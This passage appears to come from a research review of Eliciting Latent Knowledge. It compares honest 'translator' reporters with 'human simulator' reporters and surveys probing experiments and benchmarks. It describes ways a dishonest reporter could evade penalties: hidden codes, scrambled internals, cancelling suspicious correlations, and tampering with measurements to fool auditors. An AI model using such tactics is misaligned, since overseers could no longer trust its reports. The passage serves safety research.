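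One objection to the counterexample is that the simulated human may also become more complex. If the labels come from people who have learned all they can with the help of AI, the simulator has to model what those people have learned. Developers with the resources to train a larger predictor can usually give labellers more help too, so both reporters would get longer. The objection is weaker if there is a limit to how complex an understanding of the world people can reach through science, however much help they have. It is also weaker if the AI helpers share most of their weights with the predictor, because the simulator can then reuse the helpers' knowledge without describing it again.

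An ontology mismatch could cause problems long before any AI reasons in terms of quarks. Christiano and colleagues point out that people already cannot recognise much of what large language models compute internally.

Some evidence suggests that what a reporter has to translate may be compact. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested a range of models with 16 differently worded questions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number per case, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as the model's degree of belief, predicted the answers well, and allowing two numbers gave no detectable improvement. However, they inferred this number from the models' answers, so it may still be hard to find in the activations. Their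 method also can't distinguish a belief about the world from a prediction of what people would accept.

### What the translation cost in Othello

Othello-GPT gives a real example of an ontology mismatch. In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the network, labelled each square black, white or empty, and reports that probes with a hidden layer predicted these labels well, while linear probes failed. On a network with random weights, the larger probes still got about 26 per cent of squares wrong, so they were not computing the board by themselves.

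*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports the later experiment with "mine" and "yours" as labels. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

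Let m be +1 for a disc of the player whose turn it is and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Then m × t is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them, so it fails on colour even if the activations encode both m and t. The whole mismatch is this one multiplication, and undoing it adds only a few bits to the translator.

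Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the information the probe reads. They pushed the activations along the probe's directions to change the owner of a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the push. Later work also supports the view that the network represents the board linearly. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the finding to variants of the game, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4 per cent accuracy for a linear probe at layer 5. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions that a linear probe reads and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33 per cent, no better than guessing, so the network seems to hold only one linear copy of the board.

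A reporter limited to the wrong labels can do worse than a naive observer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how well an observer could predict the board by knowing who placed each disc but ignoring every flip. This observer gets the colour of 80 per cent of squares right, while the linear colour probe gets 74 per cent. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, the observer gets 81 per cent and the linear probe 99. If developers had allowed only linear reporters and asked about colour, the observer who ignores flips would have looked like the better reporter.

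The Othello result therefore supports the claim that a translation can be short, but the researchers had the advantage of knowing the true board after every move, so they could see at once that the new labels worked better. In ELK, researchers could make that comparison only on cases that people can judge, and a simulator would score just as well on those.

The predictor may also not need the facts that the translator is supposed to read. Nanda and colleagues found that, towards the end of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that Othello models that had made legal moves nearly 100 per cent of the time did not generalise according to the state of the board when fine-tuned on small new tasks. Training a reporter is also a new task, so even if a predictor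 represents the state of the vault accurately, answers that do not depend on that state could still be easier to learn.

### Whether the simulator needs its own model of people

A predictor trained on human text, or on footage with people in it, has to forecast what people say and do, so it may already represent what they believe. The simulator could then read these beliefs from the predictor using only the few weights that pick out the right activations. Christiano and colleagues consider such reuse almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. They mostly set it aside because blocking it wouldn't be enough. The simulator could still learn its own human model, which might still be shorter than the translation.

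Early evidence for such representations came from attempts to find truth without labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested several methods, including contrast-consistent search, which looks for a feature that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. To each film review they added a sentence saying, at random, that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. On the language model Chinchilla, the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

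In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies but left out her opinion on the case in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answers Alice would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the first result could just be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the proposed answer. But they expect language models to have many features for other people's beliefs, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people think makes internet text easier to predict.

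Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for these features with labelled stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers trained linear probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between words. One set of probes predicted whether a statement about the milk was true, and the other predicted whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many heads could predict the truth. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80 per cent accuracy.

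In this model, then, the truth was easier to find than the belief, which favours the translator. But a linear probe could still read the belief. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations towards "true for the character, false in fact", Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent on stories with a false belief, though it fell from 95 to 85 per cent on stories with a true one. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar probes on multimodal models, which are closer to a predictor of footage, and many heads in those models captured the character's belief.

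How complex a pointer has to be depends on how the model stores beliefs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B and two other models track the beliefs of characters in short stories. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. As the model processes the story, it marks each character, container and drink by order of appearance. To answer, it uses the marks for the character and the container to look up the drink. Copying the mark for the answer from one story into another made the model answer with the drink in that position in the second story.

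If a predictor of footage works like this, it may not have a finished variable for what the viewer believes until something triggers the look-up. The simulator would then need more than one direction in the activations, though still much less than a whole model of human reasoning. These stories are also very simple, whereas a viewer of the SmartVault has to infer what happened from the footage, and the predictor would have to model that inference too.

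Models can apparently keep a person's beliefs apart from the facts with little or no training. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B answer as a historical figure in every test of identity. When they fine-tuned it on 300 in-character answers for each figure, the falsehoods that the figure had believed rose by only 0.05 on a truth probe's scale from 0 for false statements to 1 for true ones. Three hundred answers can hardly contain a person's whole view of the world, so the model must have supplied most of it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion. Disabling them makes the model much less likely to adopt the user's mistakes and leaves its factual accuracy largely intact. The model doesn't have to infer the opinion here, because the user states it.

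Larger predictors will probably make better simulators. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) shows that larger Olmo2 models answer false-belief questions more accurately, and according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models match people on many tests of this kind. But *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that this ability can break down after minor changes to a story. The survey also reports that models' internal representations of the facts are fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant details of the prompt. A simulator that relied on these belief representations would get some labels wrong that the translator gets right, which would favour the translator.

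### Two variables against one

Which reporter is simpler can depend heavily on what the predictor has already computed, as a small example shows. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that tests whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Let the 38th, u, be the room the diamond is in and the 187th, v, be the room its pedestal is in, with 0 and 1 standing for two rooms. The diamond can be on its pedestal only if u = v, and for simplicity assume that it always is when they match. Suppose the predictor also has a variable for whether the scene will look safe to a viewer. The human simulator reads only that variable.

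The simulator is a linear probe of rank 1. No linear probe of any rank can do the translator's job, because the difference u − v is 0 when the rooms match and either −1 or 1 when they don't, and a linear probe cannot single out the middle value. Two hidden units are enough:

answer = 1 − relu(u − v) − relu(v − u)

This is 1 if the rooms match and 0 otherwise. Both units read the same direction, u − v, so the first layer's weights also have rank 1. A cap on rank therefore excludes the translator if the reporter must be linear, but does not distinguish it from the simulator if the reporter may have a hidden layer.

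To compare the two reporters in bits, suppose the predictor has 1,024 variables, so naming one takes 10 bits, and suppose each operation, such as testing for equality, takes 2 bits. The table includes another simulator, for a predictor with no "looks safe" variable. This simulator has to compute the viewer's belief by combining six variables with five operations.

| Reporter | Bits, 1,024 variables | Bits, about a million variables |
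|---|---|---|
| Simulator that reads "looks safe" | 10 | 20 |
| Translator that tests u = v | 22 | 42 |
| Simulator that works out "looks safe" | 70 | 130 |

If the predictor has 1,024 variables, a penalty on bits favours the simulator by 12 bits when one of those variables is "looks safe", and the translator by 48 bits when none is. If the predictor already computed whether the two rooms match to make its predictions, the translator would need only 10 bits, the same as the simulator that reads "looks safe", and the penalty would not distinguish between them.

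A lead of 12 bits is small. Under a prior that halves a reporter's probability for each extra bit, the simulator starts out 4,096 times as likely as the translator, and ordinary labels don't change these odds, however many there are. But two staged thefts that fool the viewer would reverse the odds if the developers label them correctly. If both reporters are 99 per cent confident in their answers, the two cases favour the translator by 13.3 bits. However, a simulator of the thief would fit the staged cases too.

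### What wrong labels cost the translator

A regulariser may not select the translator even if the translator is simpler. If the labels contain learnable mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss, and this advantage can outweigh its larger penalty.

Suppose people label 100,000 yes-or-no cases and get 1 per cent of them wrong, always for reasons that a model of the labellers would predict. The translator gives its own answer in every case. The best it can do is to assign that answer a probability of 99 per cent. Its average cost per label is then the binary entropy of the error rate:

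H(0.01) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.0808 bits

For 100,000 labels this comes to about 8,080 bits. A simulator that predicts every mistake with certainty pays nothing for the labels, so it can afford a description up to 8,080 bits longer than the translator's. (The earlier crossover calculation used a smaller figure, 0.066 bits per label, because the simulator there was also only 99 per cent confident.)

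Whether 8,080 bits matter depends on how the simulator gets its human model. The sizes in this table are all invented. The translator takes 10,000 bits to describe. The first simulator learns a human model with a million weights, at 3 bits each. The second reuses part of what the predictor knows about people. The last reads the viewer's belief from 500 activations, also at 3 bits per weight.

| Simulator | Description (bits) | Shorter total, perfect labels | Shorter total, 1% mistakes |
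|---|---|---|---|
| Learns its own human model | 3,000,000 | Translator, by 2,990,000 | Translator, by 2,981,920 |
| Reuses part of the predictor's | 15,000 | Translator, by 5,000 | Simulator, by 3,080 |
| Reads the belief from the predictor | 1,500 | Simulator, by 8,500 | Simulator, by 16,580 |

The mistakes change which reporter is simpler only in the middle row. A simulator that has to learn how people reason from scratch would need about 37 million labels with the same error rate before its savings exceeded the size of the human model. If the simulator needs only a pointer, it is the simpler reporter even with perfect labels.

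The simulator saves fewer bits if it cannot predict the mistakes exactly. If it can only narrow them down to 2,000 cases, half of which are wrong, it needs 2,000 bits for those cases and saves about 6,080. If the mistakes are random, it needs as many bits as the translator and saves nothing.

Mistakes that all follow one pattern may not favour a full simulator either. Suppose the labellers go wrong only when someone holds a photograph up to the camera. A translator could reproduce all of these mistakes by adding the rule "answer yes if there is a photograph", which might take 100 bits. At 10,100 bits, it would still be shorter than the 15,000-bit simulator, and it would answer honestly except when there is a photograph. But each different kind of mistake needs another rule, and if there are enough of them, a model of the labellers is shorter.

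Developers could also multiply the complexity penalty. In the middle row, any multiplier above about 1.6 gives the translator the better score despite the mistakes. But a larger penalty also favours reporters cruder than either. A reporter that needs 100 bits and matches 90 per cent of the labels, with another 46,900 bits to correct the rest, beats the translator once the multiplier exceeds about 3.9. Developers would have to choose a multiplier between these limits without knowing how long the translator or the simulator is.

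Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing the number of mistakes. They suggest, for example, comparing each answer with an alternative and penalising it only if a person is confident that it is clearly worse, so that doubtful judgments do not count against the translator. An AI critic could also point out ways in which a label might be wrong. Using fewer labels would reduce the number of mistakes too. At the same error rate, the translator would need only 808 bits to account for the mistakes in 10,000 labels. But the reporter should not share weights with the predictor in order to need fewer labels, since sharing makes it easier to reuse the predictor's model of people.

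They also suggest looking for the few labels that make training favour the simulator. If training on perfect data would produce the translator, a small number of labelling mistakes must be responsible. Developers could take cases outside the training set where the two reporters disagree, work out which training labels most affect the answers there, and then check those labels more carefully or discard them.

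## Penalising computing time and other properties of the reporter

A penalty on size fails whenever the human simulator has the shorter description, but the human simulator also differs from the intended reporter in other ways. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats it as one example of a broader fault, in which a reporter learns to reason on its own instead of using what the predictor has computed. Language researchers worry about the same fault when they ask whether a probe has learned the task. A penalty could target that reasoning through its computing time, the activations it starts from, or the pattern of answers it produces. Christiano and colleagues worked out several such penalties and found a counterexample to each.

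### Computing time

The human simulator has to run inference over the human's whole network to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator only looks up what the predictor has already inferred. Developers could therefore add the reporter's running time to its loss, if the reporter's design lets it do more work on some cases than on others.

But the translator may also be slow. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question could involve very many of them, and even a quick operation on each would take a long time in total. In the Game of Life example, checking for an object takes time proportional to its number of cells. The people in that world see only coarse counts, so their inference time grows more slowly.

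This would decide the question if the simulator always took the same time, but inference can be arbitrarily hard. A simulator that infers what happened as well as possible has to keep searching for explanations of the footage. The translator starts from an inference the predictor has already made, and the time this saves may grow with the predictor.

The translator's head start saves little time if the human-labelled cases are easy, because the simulator then reaches the right answer after a fixed amount of work, however large the predictor is. Adding hard problems does not help if the predictor cannot solve them either. For example, it cannot feasibly read a well-encrypted message, so the translator has no answer to look up. The training data would need problems that the predictor has solved, that take a lot of computation to solve from the footage, and that people can still label correctly.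 Translation would also have to save more time than any other shortcut the simulator could adopt.

Christiano and colleagues do not rule out such a dataset, and they find this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones. They would even accept a dishonest reporter that used direct translation as one of its steps, because developers might be able to extract that step.

### Small reporters and fast reporters

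The essay *Musings on the Speed Prior* is more sceptical of this proposal. The fastest way to fit a set of labels is often to store them all, so a strong enough penalty on time produces a lookup table. Developers therefore need to penalise size as well, but that may again favour the simulator. The essay illustrates this conflict with invented numbers.

| Reporter | Size (bits) | Steps per question |
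|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Direct translator | 10,000 | 20 |
| Lookup table | 100,000 | 10 |

Suppose the total penalty is the size plus w times the number of steps. The simulator has the lowest penalty if w is below 0.16, the translator over the wide range from 0.16 to 9,000, and the lookup table if w is above 9,000. But if the human-labelled cases are so easy that the simulator needs only 15 steps, the simulator is smaller and faster than the translator, so the translator doesn't have the lowest penalty at any value of w.

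The result also depends on how the penalty combines running time with program length. Levin complexity, a standard measure in computer science, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Under this measure, cutting 50,000 steps to 20 lowers the penalty by only 11 bits, and the simulator has the lower penalty by nearly 8,000 bits.

A small program can be slow and a large one fast. A loop takes few bits to write but many steps to run, whereas a table takes many bits to write but few steps to consult. In the essay's example, a model learns how balls bounce around in a box. A penalty on size favours one rule for collisions between any two balls, while a penalty on time favours checking only the pairs that were near each other in the training data, which fails once the balls mix. A translator trained with a time penalty could fail in a similar way, by looking for the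 diamond only where it appeared during training.

The essay's preferred measure is circuit size, the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes the reporter's answers. This counts both description and computation, so there is no weight w to choose. But according to the essay, there is no particular reason why this balance should favour the translator. A commenter adds that lookup tables are not always fastest in circuits, because the longest chain of gates in a table with n entries grows with log n, while a rule that reads a single digit needs a chain of constant length.

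Researchers rarely limit a probe's running time, and with the usual designs they have little need to. A linear or multilayer probe uses each weight once per input, so the number of weights largely determines how many multiplications it performs. Limiting the hidden units therefore also limits running time. A separate time penalty matters only for reporters that can reuse weights in a loop or skip most of them.

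A probe with few layers can also take only a few steps in sequence, so it cannot run a long inference of its own. The same limit applies to a shallow reporter in ELK, but it only excludes simulators that do the human reasoning themselves. If the predictor has already worked out what a viewer will believe, a very shallow reporter can read the result.

### Whether the predictor bounds the translator

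Researchers disagree about how much computation the translator may need. One view is that in the worst case it could need any amount, so no training process with finite computation could be sure to find it, and anyone who hopes to solve ELK must first show that the amount is bounded. The opposing view is that the translator can grow without limit, but only as the predictor grows. If it always needed 0.1 per cent of the predictor's computation, it would become enormous along with the predictor but still add little to the total computation.

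The argument for limiting the reporter's computing time depends on a definition of knowledge under which the predictor knows a fact only when its computation uses that fact to lower its loss. Recovering the fact should then take no more computation than the predictor uses, plus an amount that depends on the human's concepts.

Critics object that this definition covers only what the predictor represents explicitly. The predictor may represent the diamond's location and the vault's boundaries, but determining whether the diamond is inside the vault takes a further calculation, and such questions can be arbitrarily complicated. The definition may also exclude the fact that the developers most want to know. Once the predictor has worked out that a screen will cover the camera, what happens to the diamond behind it may not affect the footage, in which case the predictor would have no use for that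 information.

A bound for a fixed list of questions is easier to defend. Developers could break each question into simpler ones until they can read the answers from the predictor's variables, then add up the computation. A few questions might be enough for the SmartVault. But a translator that takes little compute to run may still take a great deal of compute to find. Two predictors can also make the same forecasts from different internal variables, so a penalty that doesn't take the predictor into account may select the translator for one and the simulator for the other.

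### What the reporter reads

The predictor computes the predicted footage last. The simulator needs that footage, while the translator needs only the state of the room, which the predictor works out earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads. They compare this to attaching a reporter at every layer and preferring the earliest. The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading the raw input and redoing the predictor's work.

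Suppose the predictor works through events minute by minute. In minute 3, a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and in minute 8 the screen rips. The translator can answer "gone" from the activations for minute 3, but the simulator needs those for minute 8 to determine that a viewer will notice the theft.

In other cases the viewer's belief becomes certain first. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera in minute 2 so that it will always show the diamond, and will take the diamond in minute 6 only if nobody can notice. In minute 2, the diamond may or may not be taken later, but it is already certain that no viewer will believe it has gone. A reporter could stop as soon as it can predict either the truth or the viewer's belief. The two agree on human-labelled cases, so this shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy there, and training will favour it if it saves more time on those cases than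 the extra checking takes. In the robbery example, this reporter answers "safe" in minute 2.

Several entries for the ELK prize limited how many activations the reporter reads rather than how late they come. The Alignment Research Center found problems with three versions:

- If the reporter chooses what to read, it can exploit cases where fewer activations are enough to predict the viewer's belief than the truth.
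- If developers fix the set in advance, they may exclude the translator. A predictor might keep a running list of claims in some internal language, where the position of a fact depends on what the predictor noticed first.
- If developers choose a random set, they hope it will sometimes be enough for the translator but not the simulator. This is unlikely if the simulator needs far fewer activations.

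For example, suppose the translator needs 1,000 particular activations and the simulator needs three others. If developers keep each activation with a probability of 99.9 per cent, they have a 37 per cent chance of keeping all 1,000 but a 99.7 per cent chance of keeping the simulator's three.

Researchers who train probes usually fix which activations the probe can read, giving it one word's vector from one layer. This is reasonable for parts of speech, because the word's own vector is the obvious place to look. But in ELK, nobody knows in advance where the predictor stores the diamond's location.

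Restricting the reporter to a single vector may not remove much information either. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that a language model's final activations determine the whole prompt, so the restriction only makes the information harder to compute. Limits on what the reporter reads therefore need to be combined with limits on its computation. A shallow probe on an early layer has both limits and comes closest to the penalty on late activations. But beliefs can appear before the late layers, since Zhu and colleagues could read a story character's beliefs from Mistral-7B's middle layers.

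### Working with only one predictor

The translator is specific to one predictor, and gives nonsense for a predictor that uses the same variables for something else. The simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with almost any predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors for which its answers look plausible to people.

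One argument for this penalty is based on description length. If a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, but only 16 predictors work with the translator, then identifying the right predictor takes only 4 more bits once the translator is known. The translator and predictor together may therefore have a shorter description than the simulator and predictor, even if the translator is longer than the simulator.

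Nobody can count all possible predictors, so Christiano and colleagues propose searching for the simplest alternative predictor that works with the reporter. Apart from a term for implausible answers, the penalty is

C(predictor) − C(simplest alternative) + C(reporter)

where C is a measure of complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the predictor has complexity 1,000. A translator of complexity 600 that works with nothing simpler has a penalty of 1,000 − 1,000 + 600 = 600. A simulator of complexity 300 that also works with a predictor of complexity 100 has a penalty of 1,000 − 100 + 300 = 1,200, so the translator wins.

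A simulator can evade this by storing a description of the predictor it expects and giving nonsense whenever it finds a different one. It needs only one random spot check per question, so this takes little time. Storing the description raises the simulator's own complexity to 1,300, so the translator still has the lower penalty. But a predictor can be simple even when it models a huge number of atoms, because it can apply the same few laws to all of them. If the predictor's complexity is only 200 and the translator's is still 600, this simulator has a penalty of 500 and is preferred to the translator.

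The simulator could also exploit the formula by storing only the predictor's total complexity, a single number, and giving nonsense for any simpler predictor. Its penalty would then be little more than 300, even for the complicated predictor.

Some prize entries instead proposed looking for signs of human reasoning inside the reporter, for example by training a second model, in effect a probe, to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a simulator with deliberately scrambled internals, from which a second model can learn nothing useful. If simulation is much simpler than translation, a scrambled simulator may still be simpler than the translator.

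### Consistency between cases

A human simulator can give a plausible answer in every case and still produce a strange pattern across many cases. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a harmless-looking use of the computer's memory is the first step in corrupting the camera. When this happens, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent. The labellers can see the memory use but don't understand it, so they put the chance of tampering at 1 per cent. Both put the chance that the vault stops the robber at 1 per cent.

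The diamond will look safe in about half of these cases. In that half, the simulator copies a person's reasoning that either the vault worked or someone tampered with the camera, with equal odds. Across all cases, it reports tampering in 25 per cent and a safe diamond in 25 per cent, but hardly ever both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent, a safe diamond in 1 per cent and both in about 0.5 per cent, as expected if the two are independent. Developers could therefore penalise the simulator for the suspicious correlation between its reports.

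If the comparisons are chosen at random, the reporter cannot know which other cases its answer has to fit, so honesty might be the way to stay consistent that takes the least computation. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the result in complexity theory that a questioner with little computing power can verify far more by questioning two powerful parties who cannot communicate than by questioning one.

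But a reporter could start from the simulator's answers, look for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust its answers to cancel them. It would have to know which way people are wrong about the memory use, which seems to require running the predictor on many cases. A much smaller model might be enough, however. If the human's model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N may detect the human's error, and the reporter could run it many times with less computation than translation takes. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth, though they call this argument far from watertight.

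One prize proposal penalised answers that change abruptly. In the Alignment Research Center's illustration, a robber hides the theft behind a screen that goes up faster on each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The simulator answers "gone" nine times and then "safe", while the translator's answers barely change. Limiting a linear probe's weights works similarly, since small weights stop its output from changing quickly with the activations. However, similar activations can represent very different worlds. If a predictor stores sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what that state describes.

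Another approach is to train a series of increasingly capable predictors and penalise only the change from each reporter to the next. The translator may be the simplest reporter for the first predictor, and updating it may remain a smaller change than switching to a simulator. This fails if a predictor starts to model the world in a second way, for example by modelling the Game of Life in terms of cells as well as objects. The translator suddenly has to translate the second model too, and adding a simulator may be a smaller change. The reporter would then probably translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a human for the rest.

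### Answers that another model has to use

Rewarding a reporter for answers that vary with the predictor's state fails because the reporter can use that state as a random seed to choose a story. Many prize entries therefore rewarded answers that a second AI could use, most often to reconstruct the predictor's activations. A second AI with limited computing power may be unable to work back from the story to the seed.

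The reporter can still pass information in code. It could vary its wording without changing the meaning, or give arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot judge. Developers can block the simplest codes by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center's harder counterexample uses facts that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers can exclude irrelevant questions, but in the cases that matter the footage also leaves open whether someone tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

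Other entries made the predictor depend on the reporter. Partway through its work, the predictor would describe the situation in human terms to a model that reasons as people do, then continue from that model's conclusions. A human simulator would not help the predictor, because it has to do the human reasoning itself before it can describe anything. But a dishonest description could save the predictor more work than an honest one. The reporter could give a description almost unrelated to the vault, of a room containing a computer whose output determines what happens next. It could choose the computer's program so that the human model carries out whatever calculation the predictor needs.

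Another option is to compress the predictor's state until it contains enough information to answer a set of questions but no longer reveals the footage. Capping a linear probe's rank is a simple form of this. However, one efficient way to compress the state is to work out what people would believe and store only that. The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether this is computationally feasible, since the most direct method goes through every possible world. The center expects the best compressor to translate in some places and simulate in others.

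None of these penalties guarantees that training produces the translator, but Christiano and colleagues would still use several of them. They would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that learns the labels but fails on hard cases will most likely repeat what people would have concluded anyway, so an unexpected alarm deserves attention even if only a few reporters raise it. This reasoning fails if training rewards the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

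## Experiments in which the hidden truth is known

On a real hard case, developers cannot tell a direct translator from a human simulator, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can study the problem using hard questions whose answers they know. They train the reporter only on easy cases, then score it on the hard ones. By testing reporters of different capacity, they can also see whether the simpler ones are more often right.

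### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt names "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it names "Bob". In one dataset the model judges whether a sum is correct, and Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. Each of the 12 datasets has its own mistake and measure of difficulty. Fine-tuning eight base models on each dataset produced 96 "quirky" models.

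The reporters were linear probes, trained only on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt. For these prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that reads either one fits the labels. The test used the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the truth and the model's answer often differ.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on this test (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking). A probe trained to follow Bob's answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained on true answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment on recurrent networks, a different design of language model, and reports AUROCs above 0.70.

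All seven types of probe were linear, so the experiment does not compare linear probes with more powerful ones. They differ in how freely they fit the data. A difference-in-means probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, which leaves nothing to optimise. It recovered 69 per cent of the gap, against 68 per cent for logistic regression, which tunes every weight. The difference-in-means probe did better on sums (87 per cent against 74) and worse at judging whether one sentence implies another (65 against 83).

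The choice of layer mattered more. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, but some probes on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore compared layers on the kind of question the probes had trained on, and used the earliest layer where the probe's improvement over guessing was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's. This rule needs no labels for hard cases, and it resembles Christiano and colleagues' idea of penalising a reporter for reading late activations. It helps only if the model computes the truth before the alternative, as these models apparently did.

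Two methods that look for truth without labels, one of them contrast-consistent search, rarely followed the model's output, but each recovered only 54 per cent of the gap. When Mallen and colleagues added the hard questions, unlabelled, to the methods' training data, the figures fell to 15 and 36 per cent. Any advantage these methods had came from a learning bias.

### Tampered measurements

The alternative to the truth in that experiment is the model's own answer. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses an alternative closer to the human simulator, which answers according to what the sensors show. In its version of the SmartVault, short Python programs put a diamond in a list, and a "robber" and a "protector" then act on it. Three measurements check the result: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether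 the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can tamper with them by leaving behind a rock as hard as a diamond, or by rewriting the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine.

The predictor was a language model that first learned to predict the measurements. The simplest reporters were then trained on a trusted set of programs in which the measurements are always right. In the test programs, all three measurements indicate a diamond, and the reporter has to rank programs that kept the diamond above programs that faked the measurements. Three other datasets have the same structure, including one made up of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors.

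On the stories, linear probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they rated faked successes above real ones. A probe trained on true labels from the wider set was almost perfect. Linear probes therefore had enough capacity to read the truth, but training on the trusted set made them pick up some other feature.

Methods that also used the untrusted cases did better. One trains a probe to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree, since a failed attempt at tampering may corrupt some measurements but not others. It gave the best results on the stories, and four methods clearly beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. In another dataset, the task is to tell whether code that passes its tests is correct. None of the new methods beat fine-tuning the whole model on this task, which is by far the largest reporter, though every method did poorly because the model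 could hardly predict the test results. Roger and colleagues add that this dataset has no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. An AI that tampers only when it is sure to succeed would also leave no such evidence.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put no limit on the reporter's capacity. They fine-tuned all of GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, including the mistaken labels. If GPT-4 had only learned to predict the weaker model's labels, it would have repeated that model's mistakes and done no better. On ordinary language tasks, it instead recovered about half of the performance gap between the weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on true labels. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when training also rewarded confident answers, which biases learning without setting a hard limit on capacity.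 It did much worse at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

A very large reporter can thus avoid copying some of the mistakes in its labels, even though copying them all would score higher in training. Burns and colleagues argue that this may not hold in ELK, because future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make a human labeller's mistakes easier to copy. GPT-4 can already do the tasks, but it may have no ready-made features for imitating a small language model, so it would have to learn to do so from scratch. In terms of description length, this is the favourable case in which the simulator is much longer than the translator. GPT-4's training text also contained human-level answers to similar questions, so its knowledge may have been unusually easy to elicit.

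### Two probes of equal capacity

The two linear probes from Jayabahu's secret-bit game are the clearest example of reporters giving different results. They agreed on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rivals.

The two probes with such different scores came from a test of how much the wording of the prompt matters. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction about rivals, ranging from a hint to consider whether revealing the bit is wise, to an order to lie every time. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. He fitted a probe to the ally trials of one version, the reference, and froze it. For each of the other 14 versions, he compared the frozen probe with a new one fitted to that version's own ally trials. The two probes with different scores are the new one and the frozen one for a single version. In rival trials, the new probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe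 from 0.875 to 1.000.

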